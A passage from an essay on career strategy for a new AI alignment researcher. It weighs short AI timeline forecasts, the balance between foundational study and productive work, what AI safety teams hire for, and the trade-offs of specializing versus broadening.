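All this assumes that human researchers will have work to do for some years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now doubts this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose fully automated research over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before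 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched this figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate covers only Anthropic.

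The same group had published a slower forecast in February. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this.

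For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his own work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed at all three, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

These forecasts are about AI research in general. Alignment could be slower to automate if there is no clear way to score answers to its most important questions. People might then still have to judge alignment research while AI systems were rapidly making each other more capable. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so work done before one arrives could matter a great deal.

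### Dividing the time

A short horizon favours using the skills a person already has, because there is little time to benefit from new ones. With a longer horizon, it makes more sense to learn foundations such as statistics, which lose value slowly. Having more time similarly makes it worthwhile to try more areas.

Suppose that the graduate can already produce one unit of useful work a month. Three months spent only on foundations would raise her rate to 1.2, six months to 1.35 and 12 months to 1.5. If she starts with x months of foundations, works at rate m afterwards, and has T months before AI makes her work unnecessary, she will produce:

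(T − x) × m

The rates are invented, but they reflect diminishing returns to study. They give these totals:

| Plan | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foundations | 12.0 | 36.0 | 120.0 |
| 3 months of foundations first | 10.8 | 39.6 | 140.4 |
| 6 months of foundations first | 8.1 | 40.5 | 153.9 |
| 12 months of foundations first | 0 | 36.0 | 162.0 |
| Work for a year, then 6 months of foundations | 12.0 | 36.3 | 149.7 |

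If she doesn't know which column applies to her, the last plan is the safest of the five, because it is never more than about 10% behind the best plan for any column. Postponing six months of study by a year produces only about four fewer units over ten years than studying first, and nearly 50% more if she has just one year. Starting with three months of foundations is almost as safe, since it is never more than about 13% behind. If she studies for a full year first and the shortest forecast is right, she would produce nothing.

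The calculation would be different for a beginner. If the graduate could produce only 0.3 units a month now, and three months of study would raise that to 1, she should study first even with one year left. She would produce 9 units that way, compared with 3.6 if she started work at once. So beginners with short horizons should still learn the basics, but focus on the ones that a particular project needs, preferably learning them from someone already working on it.

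She can also make study and work overlap. If she joined a team that was testing deception probes, she could take charge of testing them on unfamiliar data to see whether they relied on accidental patterns. The team would get a useful result within weeks while she learned experimental design. She might spend four days a week on a project like this and one studying statistics, then change the balance after a year.

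### Whether to plan around a forecast

One reason to take short forecasts seriously is that every plan assumes some horizon. Someone who spends five years on a PhD before doing any alignment research is assuming a long one, even if she never thinks about AI forecasts. If the horizon is short, she can't make up for the lost time later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experienced forecasters had underestimated language models on three tests.

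However, forecasts change faster than careers can, and a graduate who rebuilt her two-year plan after each new forecast would hardly finish anything. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive forecast.

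Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. A forecast that AI research will soon be automated is a good enough reason for a researcher to choose a six-month project over a two-year one, because she loses little if the forecast is wrong. It is a poor reason to spend all her savings or leave a degree a few months before finishing, since she might need the savings and the degree if automation takes another ten years.

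She could also decide in advance what would change her plan. For example, she might move away from designing experiments if models began to check for noise without being reminded, and worry about the value of her judgment of proposals if a model agreed with safety researchers as often as the researchers agree with one another. She shouldn't count on a clear signal, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

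## What research teams hire for

When her two years of funding end, the graduate will need a team that wants what she has learned. An alignment team needs many skills, but it may not want each new member to have many.

### What safety teams wanted in 2024

In early 2024, the fellowship programme MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. MATS (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sorted researchers into three types:

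- *Connectors* link theory to experiments and propose new research directions. They often take a long time to produce useful work.
- *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research, but are most useful managing people and projects, which makes everyone else more productive.

| Where people work | Most wanted | Next |
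|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

According to one co-author, many interviewees said they could use about 50 more iterators and ten amplifiers to manage them, but only one or two connectors. Small organizations had little use for another connector because most existed to pursue their founder's ideas. A reader objected that asking organizations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Low demand for connectors therefore doesn't show that the field has enough new ideas.

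These types describe how people work rather than how many methods they know. MATS counted both Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez as iterators, though Nanda became known for work in one field and Perez has contributed to a wide range of projects. It also described most connectors as fixed on a single agenda, even though they need to know many people's ideas.

How much depth a job requires depends on the role. According to 80,000 Hours, research leads, who propose projects and set a team's direction, need stronger research taste and theoretical understanding, and the vast majority have a PhD. Contributors, who carry out the research, need to be very good at programming. Many are engineers, and some engineering jobs require little knowledge of AI safety. One hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex feature or fix a very serious bug in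 a major machine learning library. Someone who had spent six months on each of four alignment methods could easily fail that test.

Theory is different. The Alignment Research Center, which hires theorists, listed broad knowledge of maths and computer science among its four tests of fit.

### What has changed since

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. In *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, Teichman reported that technical teams still preferred iterators, but that most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Teichman later commented that the companies were looking for a mix of the two, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste".

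Organizations didn't have enough senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. AI tools made this worse because juniors often accepted badly designed AI-written code, while experienced engineers noticed the flaws. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for purely technical work within two to five years.

The research teams trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate more than they trusted publications or interviews. Some found that even a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well under close supervision. This probably favours some depth, because a mentor who has watched a candidate take one project from a vague question to a checked result can vouch for the candidate's independence. That is harder if the candidate has only had a brief introduction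 to each of four methods.

Teichman does recommend that researchers be broad in one way, by knowing which threats are plausible, which agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. The graduate could learn much of this by reading and talking to people, without giving up her specialty.

80,000 Hours' job board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Most were for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire more senior people, but may not advertise those jobs.

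Weronika Zurek then analysed 3,654 jobs that the same board listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted how often each skill appeared:

| Skill | All postings | Postings at six AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% |

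About 23% of the research postings also listed software engineering, and 12% listed information security. These labels are too broad to show whether employers want someone who knows linear probes as well as SAEs, but they suggest that a second discipline can be useful to a researcher. Security may be a good choice, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek's review of published evidence, finds very few programmes that train people for it. She warns that AI's growing hacking ability makes future demand hard to predict.

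### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run programmes for people entering the field, announced a programme for generalists, by which they meant programme managers, operations staff, founders and chiefs of staff. Their post, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, argues that the field is short of these people. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000–2,500 people that year, and about seven other programmes to train around 300. They also reported that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract five or fewer qualified applicants despite receiving hundreds of applications.

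The fellowship figures are weaker evidence of a shortage of generalists than they look. By the same post's estimate, a few thousand people do research in the field and a few hundred do other work, so there are very roughly ten research jobs for every other job. The programmes train seven or eight researchers for every generalist, which is not obviously out of line with that ratio. The case for a shortage therefore rests mostly on accounts of hiring from unnamed organizations. Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to emphasize the need, because they were recruiting for their programme.

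Employers may be causing some of the shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study based on 25 interviews with job seekers and people involved in hiring, describes an organization that received 670 applications for one special projects job. Yet jobs in the field stay open for months. One experienced professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including several interviews with the organization's leaders, two work tests totaling eight hours, and a work trial. The hiring process for a more senior job in another industry would have been less demanding.

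A reader of the Kairos and Constellation post, who does operations work at a think tank, argued that a really good manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks. One of the post's writers replied that programme managers at small organizations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers tend to misunderstand the field's priorities. Both could be right about different jobs. Zurek notes that organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that programme managers tend to need more knowledge of it.

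Employers want commitment to the mission, familiarity with the field and general competence. They aren't struggling to find people who know several research methods.

The shortage gives researchers who enjoy managing people a reason to consider doing more of it. On the podcast Into AI Safety, MATS's Ryan Kidd called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build the field. Kairos and Constellation think each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top 10%. If they are right, the graduate has more reason to become excellent at something.

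### When employers reward a specialist

A clear specialty seems to help people get their first jobs but limit them later. Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?*, studied film actors through interviews and career records from the Internet Movie Database. Being known for one type of role helped newcomers get more work, because agents and casting directors see too many people to think hard about each. "There is no real thought going into this," one agent said. As actors became established, the same reputation increasingly kept them out of other types of role.

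Academic employers also sort people by specialty. Zuckerman and colleagues found that 41 of 46 job openings for sociologists in December 2000 specified an area of specialization.

But specialists can also be at a disadvantage. Merluzzi and Phillips (2014), in *The Specialist Discount*, followed the MBA classes of 2008 and 2009 at a top American business school. Some students had focused on investment banking throughout. Merluzzi's example, in an interview with Torres, was someone who had worked at an investment bank, concentrated in finance at business school and interned in investment banking. These specialists were less than half as likely to get more than one offer as similar candidates entering banking from more varied backgrounds, and their starting bonuses were over $20,000 lower. Merluzzi told Torres that the gap reached $48,000 in some cases. Miester, in *For MBAs, it pays to be well-rounded*,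 reports that the researchers also found a disadvantage in marketing and corporate finance.

Merluzzi and Phillips expect specialists to lose out when three conditions hold together:

1. Employers already have a reliable way to judge ability, such as admission to a selective school.
2. Candidates chose their own experience, so employers treat it as a sign of what they can do.
3. Specialists are common.

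A focused record can still be an advantage where specialists are rare or employers know little about a candidate's ability, according to Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded*.

The study covers one school during a financial crisis, so alignment researchers shouldn't expect a discount of the same size. The conditions under which the discount appeared are more useful to them. If the graduate applies to a team that has never heard of her, a clear specialization should help her stand out. If she comes from a selective fellowship with a strong reference, and many of her competitors have also trained SAEs, another SAE project may do little for her, and a good security project might do more.

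She would still want the projects to fit together. Merluzzi and Phillips discuss a study of freelance programmers in which employers preferred people with modestly varied records to pure specialists, and preferred both to people with erratic records. This gives some support to a T-shaped record, at least for getting hired.

### Broad teams with narrow members

Suppose a team of four wants to detect deception with probes, sparse autoencoders, evaluations and monitors that read text, and has two years to prepare. If each person learns one method, the team has one person with 24 months' experience of each. If everyone divides their time equally, it has four people with six months' experience of each. If it takes a year to learn when to distrust a method, the specialists can use all four well between them, while the generalists can't use any of them well. If six months is enough, the generalists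 do just as well and cope better when somebody leaves.

The specialists also need to understand one another. The SAE expert doesn't have to know how to build a good evaluation, but she should know enough to ask whether the model recognized the test. This is the sort of breadth that McKinsey and IDEO looked for, and it takes much less time to acquire than four research skills.

Teams also need a mix of roles. A co-author of the MATS report thinks that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 iterators. That is a personal judgment, but Anthropic's interpretability team similarly reported in April 2024 that it considered managers its most important hires. A commenter who knew that team's work said that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without research engineers.

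Because of the pivot penalty, Hill and colleagues similarly advise funders to support a diverse set of specialists, so that someone is likely to be working close to the next important problem already.

This is good advice for a large funder, but it is less suited to a researcher working alone, who has to supply her own breadth, or a team of three, which can't have an expert in everything. Funders may not follow it, though. The funders MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted independent researchers to propose work in relatively few established directions, which would leave the field with many specialists in the same areas.

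### Who pays when an area fades

A funder can spread its money over many areas, while a specialist usually has only one, so an arrangement that works well for the funder can still go badly for some of the specialists. Suppose a funder supports six specialists in different areas, and each area has a 30% chance of fading within three years (an invented figure). The funder can expect about two areas to fade, and if the risks are unrelated, the chance of losing all six is less than 0.1%, but each specialist still has a 30% chance of losing hers.

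An employer could promise to pay specialists while they retrain if their area fades. If each specialist has a 30% chance of needing to retrain within three years, and retraining takes six months, the expected cost is 1.8 months' pay per person, or 5% of their pay over that period. Without this promise, a specialist whose area faded could face six months with no income. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had something close to this protection in 2025, when they changed direction together and kept their jobs.

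Small organizations would find it harder to make the same promise. Many depend on one founder's agenda, so if it fails, all their specialists may need to retrain at once, just as the organization is losing its funding. A large funder could help more easily because it supports many agendas. It could offer each grantee six months of retraining money if her area declines, and ask people outside the area to decide whether it has. The main drawback is that some researchers might choose an area less carefully, or stay longer in a weak one while they waited for the money.

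Job security also doesn't guarantee the freedom to change direction. Hollywood studios once employed actors directly, but the industry later moved to hiring them film by film. *Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market* (Zuckerman, 2005) found that typecasting restricted actors about as much under both systems. Before she accepts a specialist job, the graduate should ask whether she could spend some of her time on a neighbouring method, and what happened to the last person whose project the team dropped.
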